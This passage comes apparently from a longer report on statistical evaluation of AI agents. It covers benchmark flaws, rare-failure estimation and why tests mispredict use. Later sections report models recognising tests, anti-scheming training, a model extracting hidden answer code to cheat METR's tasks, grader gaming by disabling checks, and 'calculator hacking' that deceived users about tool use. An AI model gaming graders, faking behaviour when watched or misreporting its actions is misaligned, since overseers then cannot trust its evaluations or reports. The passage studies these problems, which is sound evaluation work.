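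In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They gave the models 165 research tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the developer allowed it, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, deliberate software faults and changed data formats.

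Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at the task. It equals 1 if all runs have the same outcome and 0 if half of them succeed. The first assistant above scores 1. The second would score 0.36 after very many runs, though with only five runs per task the average comes out higher, at about 0.49.

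Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its failures are therefore much closer to those of the first assistant, although around a third of the variation in its results still comes from differences between repeated runs of the same task. With only 26 tasks, the interval for its generalized accuracy would be roughly ±13 points. A broader measure of consistency also counts whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. On this measure, GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, where its accuracy was 62.8%, according to Princeton University's *Agent*, a summary page for the model.

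Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates into an overall reliability score, which rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled software faults well, but rewording the instructions made several of them less accurate on GAIA.

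After every task, the researchers also asked each agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at telling which of their own attempts failed. A company that wants its assistant to hand difficult cases to a person needs this second ability, which a model can lack even when its average confidence matches its success rate.

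Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. Its formula gives an agent with 95% accuracy a score of at least 0.81, and an agent that fails every task a perfect 1. Outcome consistency is therefore most informative for comparing agents of similar accuracy. The team also used a single software setup for each benchmark, and an operator who raises the temperature may get less consistent results.

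### When the test itself is wrong

All the intervals above describe random variation, under the assumption that the answers were marked correctly and that the questions measure what the buyer cares about. Adding questions narrows the interval even if neither assumption is true.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is named for. A maths question written in long prose may also test reading. The equation earlier in this section includes only one ability, θ, but the research institute Ai2 fitted a model with several abilities per question to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the surrounding software that plans the search and recovers from errors. The Stanford AIMS Lab therefore treats the model and its scaffold together as the subject of the test.

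"Safety" benchmarks can reward opposite behaviour. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward models for refusing harmful requests, ranked models almost identically, while OR-Bench-Hard tended to rank them in the opposite order. An average over several benchmarks that reward refusal would count much the same behaviour more than once, and an assistant that refused every question would score very well on it.

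The answer key may also be wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 51.6% on the full set, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*, and 67.7% on the 26 verified tasks, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Some of the difference may be because the discarded tasks were also harder. Wrong keys also distort the confidence measures, because an agent that solves a task and is rightly confident appears overconfident if its answer is marked wrong.

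The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. The model is given the code and a description of a fault, and has to write a repair that passes tests it is not shown. Before publishing the set in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review every task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a new audit of 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

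In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair need not contain. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the task description, so a working repair with a different function name fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests checked for work that was not included in the task description. For example, one description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.

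About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. A model that repaired every described fault correctly but couldn't guess the hidden requirements might score only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, with an ordinary confidence interval of ±3.4 points. The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so its 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, and the audit was unlikely to find tests that accept bad repairs.

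OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* pointed out that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark that made its rivals look better. However, the published examples of faulty tests come from public code, so anyone can inspect them.

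OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro as well and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and software engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review. Neither review covered tasks the filter had not flagged, and the engineers could consult the filter's analysis after forming their own view, so the agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it looks.

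This time, some tests rejected correct work, while others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the lower count of broken tasks is right, the leading model must have passed at least 56 of those tasks.

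## Can failures too rare to appear in testing be bounded?

A system that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean about a million failures in a billion queries. Deployed language models answer billions of queries a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), while a typical evaluation set contains hundreds or thousands. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a service with a million daily queries would average one failure a day and have at least one failure on 63% of days.

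Ordinary testing would take 3 billion queries without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate of at most one in a billion. Several of the methods below are designed to need far fewer queries because they substitute something else for the missing tests, such as a deliberately unsafe copy of the model or an assumed shape for a curve. Some methods produce an estimate, which may be too high or too low, and others produce a guarantee. A buyer should ask whether each method's result still holds if its assumption about a distribution is wrong.

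### Making failures common on purpose

Suppose one particular question makes the telephone company's assistant leak once in 10,000 replies. A tester who asks it 1,000 times will probably see no leak. With importance sampling, she instead asks an unsafe version of the model that leaks often, and then corrects for the exaggeration. Her estimate from k replies is

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h(x) is 1 if reply x contains a leak and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the real model writes x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version writes it. In the simplest case, only one reply contains a leak, and its probability is 1/10,000 under the real model and 1/2 under the unsafe one. Each leak then counts as 1/5,000 of a leak. About 500 of her 1,000 replies will be that one, so the estimate comes to about 1/10,000, which matches the real model's leak rate.

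Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made the unsafe version by steering. They compared the numbers inside the network on safe and unsafe examples, then added a multiple of the average difference to those numbers while the model wrote. This requires access to the model's parameters. They tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled tokens at random and had 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Estimates from the unsafe versions mostly agreed with those from the 10,000 ordinary attempts and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

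That check cannot confirm rates much below 1 in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison any request that produced no harm in 10,000 attempts. Some of their estimates are much lower than that. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, but for a paraphrase it was 1.5 in 1,000. For another model, the estimates were zero for the same request and 14% for a paraphrase. An estimate for one wording therefore poorly predicts how often harm will occur when thousands of customers ask in their own words.

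Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that the estimate is right on average over many repetitions, as long as the unsafe version can produce every failure that the real model can. But a tester who runs only one experiment may still get an estimate that is far too low. Suppose the assistant also leaks in a second way, once in 1,000 replies, and the unsafe version does this only once in a million. In 999 out of 1,000 experiments, the tester never sees the second kind of leak and reports a rate of 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is 11 in 10,000. In the remaining experiment, one reply receives a weight of 1,000 and raises the estimate to about 100%, which brings the average over all the experiments up to the true rate.

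The evaluator can limit the weights by drawing some replies from the real model. If she draws 100 of her 1,000 replies this way, those ordinary tests can only put an upper limit of 3% on the rate of failures that the unsafe version never produces. The result is therefore an estimate, and if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the real one, the estimate will usually be too low and the data won't show it.

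Evaluators can apply the same technique to the choice of questions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated school maths problems from templates and found that failures clustered on particular values. On one template about juggling balls, roughly 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Their program first draws all values equally often. In the next round, it raises the probability of drawing values that appeared in failures, and corrects for this with weights as before. For one model and template, this cut the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of 156.

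The results separated models that an ordinary benchmark would rank as equals. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%, where a failure means that the majority of repeated answers was wrong. The program uses observed failures to adjust its sampling, so a round without any leaves the sampling unchanged. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and template that produced too few failures. The "five nines" in the paper's title mean an error rate of 0.001%, but the reported rates are mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%.

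### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Splitting methods divide one rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a tester wants to know how often prompts cause extremely long replies, which are expensive to produce. She draws prompts at random and keeps the 10% with the longest replies. She then makes variations of these, discards any whose replies fall below the length already reached, and again keeps the longest 10%. After three rounds, the remaining prompts represent the top 1 in 1,000 of the original distribution, because

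P(extreme) = P(long) × P(longer, given long) × P(extreme, given longer)

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with as few as 200 queries. The approach requires only the text of a model's replies, so the study could include two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a program turned random numbers into prompts using the vocabulary of a separate language model, and the estimates changed substantially with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the probabilities for comparing models under controlled conditions and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

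Splitting also needs a score that rises before the failure occurs. Reply length is such a score, but a reply that is about to contain another customer's phone number may look normal until the number appears. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the network's internal numbers to judge which unfinished replies are more likely to end in the target failure, and devote more of the sampling to continuing those. All the samples still come from the original model.

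The accuracy of such estimates is hard to check because the true rate is usually unknown. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several methods on transformers of one to four layers, for which the true probabilities were available. Each method estimated how often a particular token would be the model's most likely output, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no examples and returned zero. An older method, which recombines parts of the network's internal values as if the parts were independent, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own splitting method was less biased in most cases, but it depends on a distribution fitted to those internal values, so any error in the fit affects its estimates.

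Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on which mistake is worse. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures may prefer a method that tends to overestimate their probability. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues forecast failures at a scale nobody has tested. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can fail to elicit the behaviour in every test and still have an elicitation probability of, say, 1 in 10,000. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

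Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws follows one of three types of curve. Jones and colleagues assume that one of them, the Gumbel distribution, fits when they convert each elicitation probability p into the score

ψ = −log(−log p)

In that case, the share S of queries with a score above ψ approximately satisfies

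log S = aψ + b

for high values of ψ. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to estimate the highest score in a larger deployment.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. If the trend follows a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The forecast is therefore about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 1 in 460, for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

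For the main test, a language model wrote queries meant to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250.

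The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. The forecast was too low to serve as an upper bound in 34% of cases.

In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because a single pass through the network is enough to calculate it. A model can give away the same information in many other words. In a smaller trial that counted any reply with a relevant keyword, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. Importance sampling could supply the elicitation probabilities more cheaply. Angell and colleagues did this for 7,725 paraphrased requests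 and used 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Their predictions matched the remaining requests well, although these were paraphrases of the same 309 questions.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 evaluation queries to a billion requires six. They consider this only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but in another of their experiments the forecasts were slightly too high, and the overestimate grew with the distance extrapolated. The method also assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which excludes attackers who adapt to the model. It produces an estimate without uncertainty ranges, which they leave to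 later work, and it puts no limit on the forecast's error if the tail does not follow the assumed curve.

### An exact bound on one side

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtain a bound that needs no assumption about a distribution. They fix a single prompt and treat all possible replies as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of a reply is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. A program explores part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds. Since it has found only some of them, the total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, p:

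Σ P(y) over the harmful replies y found ≤ p

If the search finds three different leaking replies with probabilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 in a million, the probability that the assistant leaks on that prompt is at least 3.5 in a million. This lower bound has no confidence level because the program calculates the probabilities instead of estimating them from samples.

To save time, the program stops following a branch as soon as the text becomes harmful and counts all its continuations as harmful too. This suits leaks, since nothing the assistant adds later can undo the disclosure of a phone number. The program uses a direction inside the network to help decide where to search, much like the steering of Angell and colleagues. If the direction is badly chosen, the search finds less, but the inequality still holds.

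Despite the "safety bounds" in the title, the bound is a minimum on the rate of harm. It can disprove the claim that an assistant never leaks, but it cannot show that leaks are rare. An upper bound would require adding up the probabilities of harmless replies. If these totaled 60%, the probability of harm could be at most 40%, so proving a rate below one in a million would require finding harmless replies with a total probability of more than 99.9999%. BEAVER, covered in a later section, calculates both upper and lower bounds without sampling. Nazeri and colleagues get their upper limits from ordinary sampling with the Clopper–Pearson method.

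Their program needs the model's token probabilities and internal numbers, and a checker that decides whether a text is harmful. In most of the experiments, the checker was a list of words, so the bound applies to the probability that a reply contains a listed word. They tested seven combinations of prompt and model, using Phi-4 and two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each run was limited to 1,000 tokens, enough for only a few dozen ordinary replies.

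With so few samples, ordinary testing usually found no harmful replies and gave a lower limit of zero. The tree search found a positive lower bound in nearly every case, but the bounds were very loose. For a request for bomb ingredients to the smaller Llama model at temperature 1, the exact lower bound was 4 in 10 million and the sampled upper limit was 5%. For the larger model at temperature 0.2, one lower bound was 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰, a rate so low that no deployment would be expected to produce the reply.

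The search did worst where harm was common. When the larger model was asked for ways to rob a bank, 8.6% of the replies sampled at temperature 1 contained a listed word. Sampling gave a lower limit of 2.4%, while the search gave an exact bound of 4 in a billion. Common failures may be spread over a very large number of different replies, and a short search finds only a few of them.

### A certificate for regulators

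In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), Levy and Perl propose that regulators certify AI systems with two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. These measure robustness, meaning how reliably a network keeps giving the right answer, such as recognising a pedestrian, when small random changes affect its input.

1. Take a photograph that the network classifies correctly and make many randomly altered copies, with no change larger than a set size.
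2. Run the network on each copy and record its highest confidence in any wrong label.
3. Test whether these confidences follow a bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation that may bring them closer to one, and test again.
4. Use the fitted bell curve to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong label would exceed a chosen threshold.

The tool needs no access to the network's internals. gRoMA repeats the procedure for a random selection of photographs and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem that holds for the average of independent draws from any distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1. But this margin covers only the random choice of photographs, not any error that the bell curves introduce into the average.

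Fitting a bell curve lets RoMA report failure rates far lower than the number of copies could show directly, but the reported rate can be wrong if rare failures don't follow the curve. Suppose the threshold lies six standard deviations above the average confidence, which corresponds to one failure in a billion, but 1 in 10,000 alterations hits a narrow flaw and makes the pedestrian disappear. A test with 1,000 copies will miss the flaw 90% of the time. The copies may then fit a bell curve perfectly, although the true failure rate is 100,000 times higher than the reported one. The check in step 3 can't detect the flaw in that case, because it covers only the copies that were drawn. Levy and Perl acknowledge that missing such a flaw could lead to a certificate for an unsafe system.

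In a cited comparison with exact calculations on 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance, RoMA's results were within 1% of the true probabilities. In a test of language models with random typing errors, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, and the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%. These are good results for failure rates of around 6%, but they provide little evidence about rates of one in a billion.

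The typing errors also produced confidences that often failed the bell-curve test, even after the transformation. When they fail, the formal guarantee does not apply, even if the estimate is accurate. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or changing the set of alterations until the confidences pass the test, for example by replacing words with similar ones instead of changing single letters, and stating which inputs the certificate omits. For a telephone company whose customers make typing errors, the certificate would then omit inputs that its assistant receives every day.

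Under the proposal, before any testing, the regulator publicly sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of input changes for which it must hold. Levy and Perl compare this rate to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate. The developer then runs the test, and the system receives a certificate only if the test's upper bound on the failure rate is no higher than the acceptable rate. Anyone with access to the system could repeat the test. A significant update would require a new certificate. The proposal covers random disturbances, not deliberate attacks.

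Their worked example is an automatic braking system with a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. It contains no measurements, and they leave the certification of a real system to future work. They point out that a developer can calculate the required sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality. For a margin t and confidence 1 − δ, it is

n = ln(1/δ) / (2t²)

With a margin of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, n is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs, each with its own set of altered copies. At a million photographs per second, this would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure calculation for ordinary tests requires only 4.6 × 10⁹ tests. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more because it doesn't take into account that failures are rare. The target is also a rate per hour, whereas gRoMA calculates a probability per altered photograph, and a camera may take many photographs a second.

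A regulator could set the same two requirements without RoMA by asking for an exact binomial limit on the failure rate. This method does not assume a bell curve, but the lowest limit that testing could establish would be much higher.

### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Levy and Perl mention conformal prediction as a possible way to avoid the bell-curve assumption. It is a method for turning a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If X is the input, Y the right answer and C(X) the set, the guarantee is

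P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose the telephone company uses a model to forward each written request to one of 40 departments, and wants a shortlist that includes the right department at least 90% of the time, so α is 0.1. The company takes 999 past requests for which staff have recorded the right department. It calculates a score for each request that is high when the model gave the right department a low probability, and uses the 900th smallest score as the threshold. For a new request, it scores every department in the same way and shortlists those that score no higher than the threshold.

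The guarantee holds because, if the new request is of the same kind as the 999 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The probability that it is among the lowest 900 is therefore at least 90%. This is true for any distribution of scores and any model, but a bad model will produce long shortlists.

The argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that every order of the 1,000 requests is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this, whatever the distribution's shape. If the distribution changes, for example because a price rise brings in a wave of complaints unlike the old requests, the new scores may tend to be higher than the old ones, and the true coverage may fall below 90% by any amount.

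Coverage is also an average over all requests. If 90% of customers write in English and 10% in Spanish, the shortlist could include the right department for 99% of the English requests and only 9% of the Spanish ones, and the overall coverage would still be 90%. The company could calculate a separate threshold for Spanish requests, but only if it had thought of that group beforehand and had enough labelled examples from it. It would face the same problem with any smaller group, such as elderly customers who write in Spanish.

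Conformal prediction does not reduce the amount of data needed for very low failure rates either. With n labelled examples, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the sorted list of scores. If α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), this position is past the end of the list, and the guarantee holds only if the method includes every department. To miss the right department at most once in a million requests without always including every department, the company would need at least 999,999 labelled examples.

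## When do test results fail to predict behaviour in use?

Suppose the telephone company pays for 3 million test conversations and finds no leak. It can now state with 95% confidence that its assistant leaks in at most one conversation in a million, but only for conversations from the distribution it tested. Let L(x) be the probability that the assistant leaks when it receives input x. The leak rate under the test distribution D is the average of L, weighted by how often each input occurs:

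p = Σ D(x) L(x)

In use, the inputs come from some other distribution D′, and the leak rate is

p′ = Σ D′(x) L(x)

If no input is more than c times as common in use as in the test, p′ is at most c times p. A price rise that triples the share of billing questions can therefore at most triple the leak rate, as long as customers ask the same billing questions as before. There is no such limit for inputs that could not have occurred in the test. If a share s of conversations is of a new kind and the rest are unchanged, the best available bound is

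p′ ≤ (1 − s)p + s

If 1% of conversations are new, the bound is about 1%, ten thousand times the rate the company demonstrated. The assistant may handle the new conversations well, but the 3 million tests provide no evidence about them.

### New users and new settings

Test results can fail to predict behaviour in use when the public gives a system different inputs from those the testers gave it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a randomised study with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. When researchers gave the scenarios directly to three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), the models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who consulted the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used any source they liked. Tests with simulated patients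 did not predict this failure either. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for details that people leave out. But a supplier whose own staff write the test conversations runs the same risk, because the staff know which details the assistant needs.

A model's behaviour can change with the setting even when the information stays the same. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hazard. In one task, the instruction is to put anything that needs to stay cold in the fridge, but one item is a Salmonella culture and the fridge is for reagents. The share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in the simplest version, where the model answers a chat question about what a robot should do, to 47% in the most realistic version, where it controls a simulated robot arm. The difference was 33 points, with a 95% interval from 22 to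 43.

The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The three closed models showed no measurable increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the open-weight models, rose from 2% to 80%. In chat it was about as safe as the two OpenAI models, so a buyer who had seen only the chat results could not have told them apart. Alt treats the figures for individual models as hypotheses because there were only eleven tasks. The chat answers were also scored by another language model.

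### Someone who searches for the failure

An attacker searches for the input x with the highest L(x) rather than drawing inputs from a fixed distribution. If the average of L is one in a million, its maximum can be anywhere from one in a million to 1.

Suppose two assistants each leak in one ordinary conversation in a million, on average. The first has the same tiny chance of leaking in every conversation, through unlucky random draws, so an attacker needs about a million attempts per leak, whatever he writes. The second leaks only in response to one odd request, which always works and turns up in one ordinary conversation in a million. Ordinary customers experience the same leak rate with both assistants, and both are equally likely to pass the company's test. But an attacker who tries ordinary requests at random on the second assistant, ten per second, will find the odd one after about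 28 hours on average, and may find it much sooner if the replies give him hints. After that, he and anyone he tells can make the assistant leak every time.

A failure probability of 10⁻⁶ under ordinary use does not measure an attacker's chance of success. More tests from the same distribution would not help, but a worst-case proof of the kind described in the next section would.

Alt's experiment includes a mild version of chosen inputs. If a model declined the unsafe task, a simulated operator insisted up to three times, with scripted messages that added no information about the hazard. When controlling a robot, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in 2 of 220 episodes (about 1%) and gave way to the operator in 54 more, for a total of 25%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never gave way in 1,131 episodes with such pressure. That is a good record against this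 script, but its messages were the same for every model and did not change in response to the model's arguments, whereas a real attacker would change his approach after each refusal.

### Questions that leaked into training

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of a benchmark. This is contamination. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the questions in some field, but a third of the benchmark's questions were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. Its expected score is

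1/3 + (2/3 × 70%) = 80%

On 500 questions, the usual interval of ±3.5 points does not reach down to 70%.

Evaluators can detect memorisation by changing the questions slightly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares scores on 89 programming tasks with scores on versions that had small changes to the requirements or the starting code. Scores fell by 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points on the changed versions. If each task ran only once, such a drop is uncertain by at least seven points either way, and the changes may also have made some tasks harder. The paper also reports more direct evidence of memorisation. Some base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, reproduced whole test questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

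Evaluators can also estimate the effect of contamination by removing the questions that appear contaminated and recalculating the score. *BenchChecker* (2026) did this for the ten leading entries on two software repair benchmarks. Success rates fell by up to 11.8% of their original value on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI had already found that models had seen some solutions, and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. The remaining questions may differ in difficulty from those removed, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

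### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) defines the resulting gap as the difference in some behaviour on the same task between conditions the model recognises as a test and conditions that look like ordinary use.

Behaviour in use could differ greatly from test results. If the telephone company's assistant recognised 99% of tests as tests and never leaked in those, only about 30 of 3,000 tests without a leak would provide any information about its behaviour in use. The upper limit on the leak rate would then be about 10% instead of 0.1%.

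In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing their own aims. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, the training reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising that they were being tested.

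OpenAI later reused scenarios from that study to compare tests with real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. The copy correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the records in every category of conventional test, and mistook 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. Often it could recognise a test from the format alone, such as an exam-style question. GPT-5.2 was much less likely to state in its own reasoning during the tasks that it was being tested. It did so in 1.2% of runs in one group of alignment tests and 26.8% in another, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

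In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models the same kind of question about 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores are lower than OpenAI's results would suggest, but Li and colleagues used different tests and took their real conversations from public sources. They also found that every model rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use, so the choice of comparison data can change the scores.

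Both experiments measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model might have this ability and never use it, or use it without any visible sign. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activations of six open models distinguished test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts contained no sign that it suspected a test. The internal difference may partly reflect the topic or style of the prompts, since the tests and the real conversations came from different datasets. Still, the absence of visible suspicion is weak evidence that a model is unaware of a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the same warning about the developer's own comparison of the model's outputs in tests and in real traffic.

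There is less evidence on whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In Alt's experiment, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. However, models suspected a test more often in the chat-like settings, where they were also safer, so the setting may explain some of that difference. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

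### High scores without the intended work

An automatic scoring program can reward something other than the ability it is meant to measure. If the telephone company's checker searches replies for stored phone numbers, an assistant that writes the digits as words will pass.

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon (METR, 2026). This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested using the same software setup. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR counted such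 attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which the tasks measure reliably |

Under the usual rule, the true value could be about 3.5 times the estimate because of sampling error. Changing the rule multiplies the estimate by at least 24. Running more tasks would narrow the intervals but would not help decide which rule to use.

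Counting a task on which the model cheated as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved it honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding such tasks avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead judged from other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

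CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, also found cheating in the logs of its own tests. It distinguishes solution contamination, such as finding a published walkthrough on the internet, from grader gaming, such as disabling the checks in a programming task. There were too many logs for people to read, so CAISI used language models to search them for a list of known kinds of cheating, with a category for anything else. Such a search can miss unfamiliar tricks, and evaluators still have to decide how to count the cheating it finds.

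### Updates after the test

Updating a model can change its failure rate even on identical inputs. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT, from disallowed sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of them in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Earlier, GPT-5.1 had introduced a new kind, "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

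Rates also changed while the model stayed the same. The typical variation during one model's time in service was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted its standing instructions and other settings during those periods, and users may have changed their habits, so the data cannot show which of these caused the variation.

### Secret questions and repeated tests

Evaluators can protect a test from contamination by keeping its questions secret. NIST has a programme for such sequestered data, covered in a later section. But a model can still recognise a secret test. In OpenAI's comparison, the detector recognised private tests about as reliably as public ones. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find flawed answer keys like those in SWE-bench Verified. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there and needs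 an assurance that the developer will not keep them for training.

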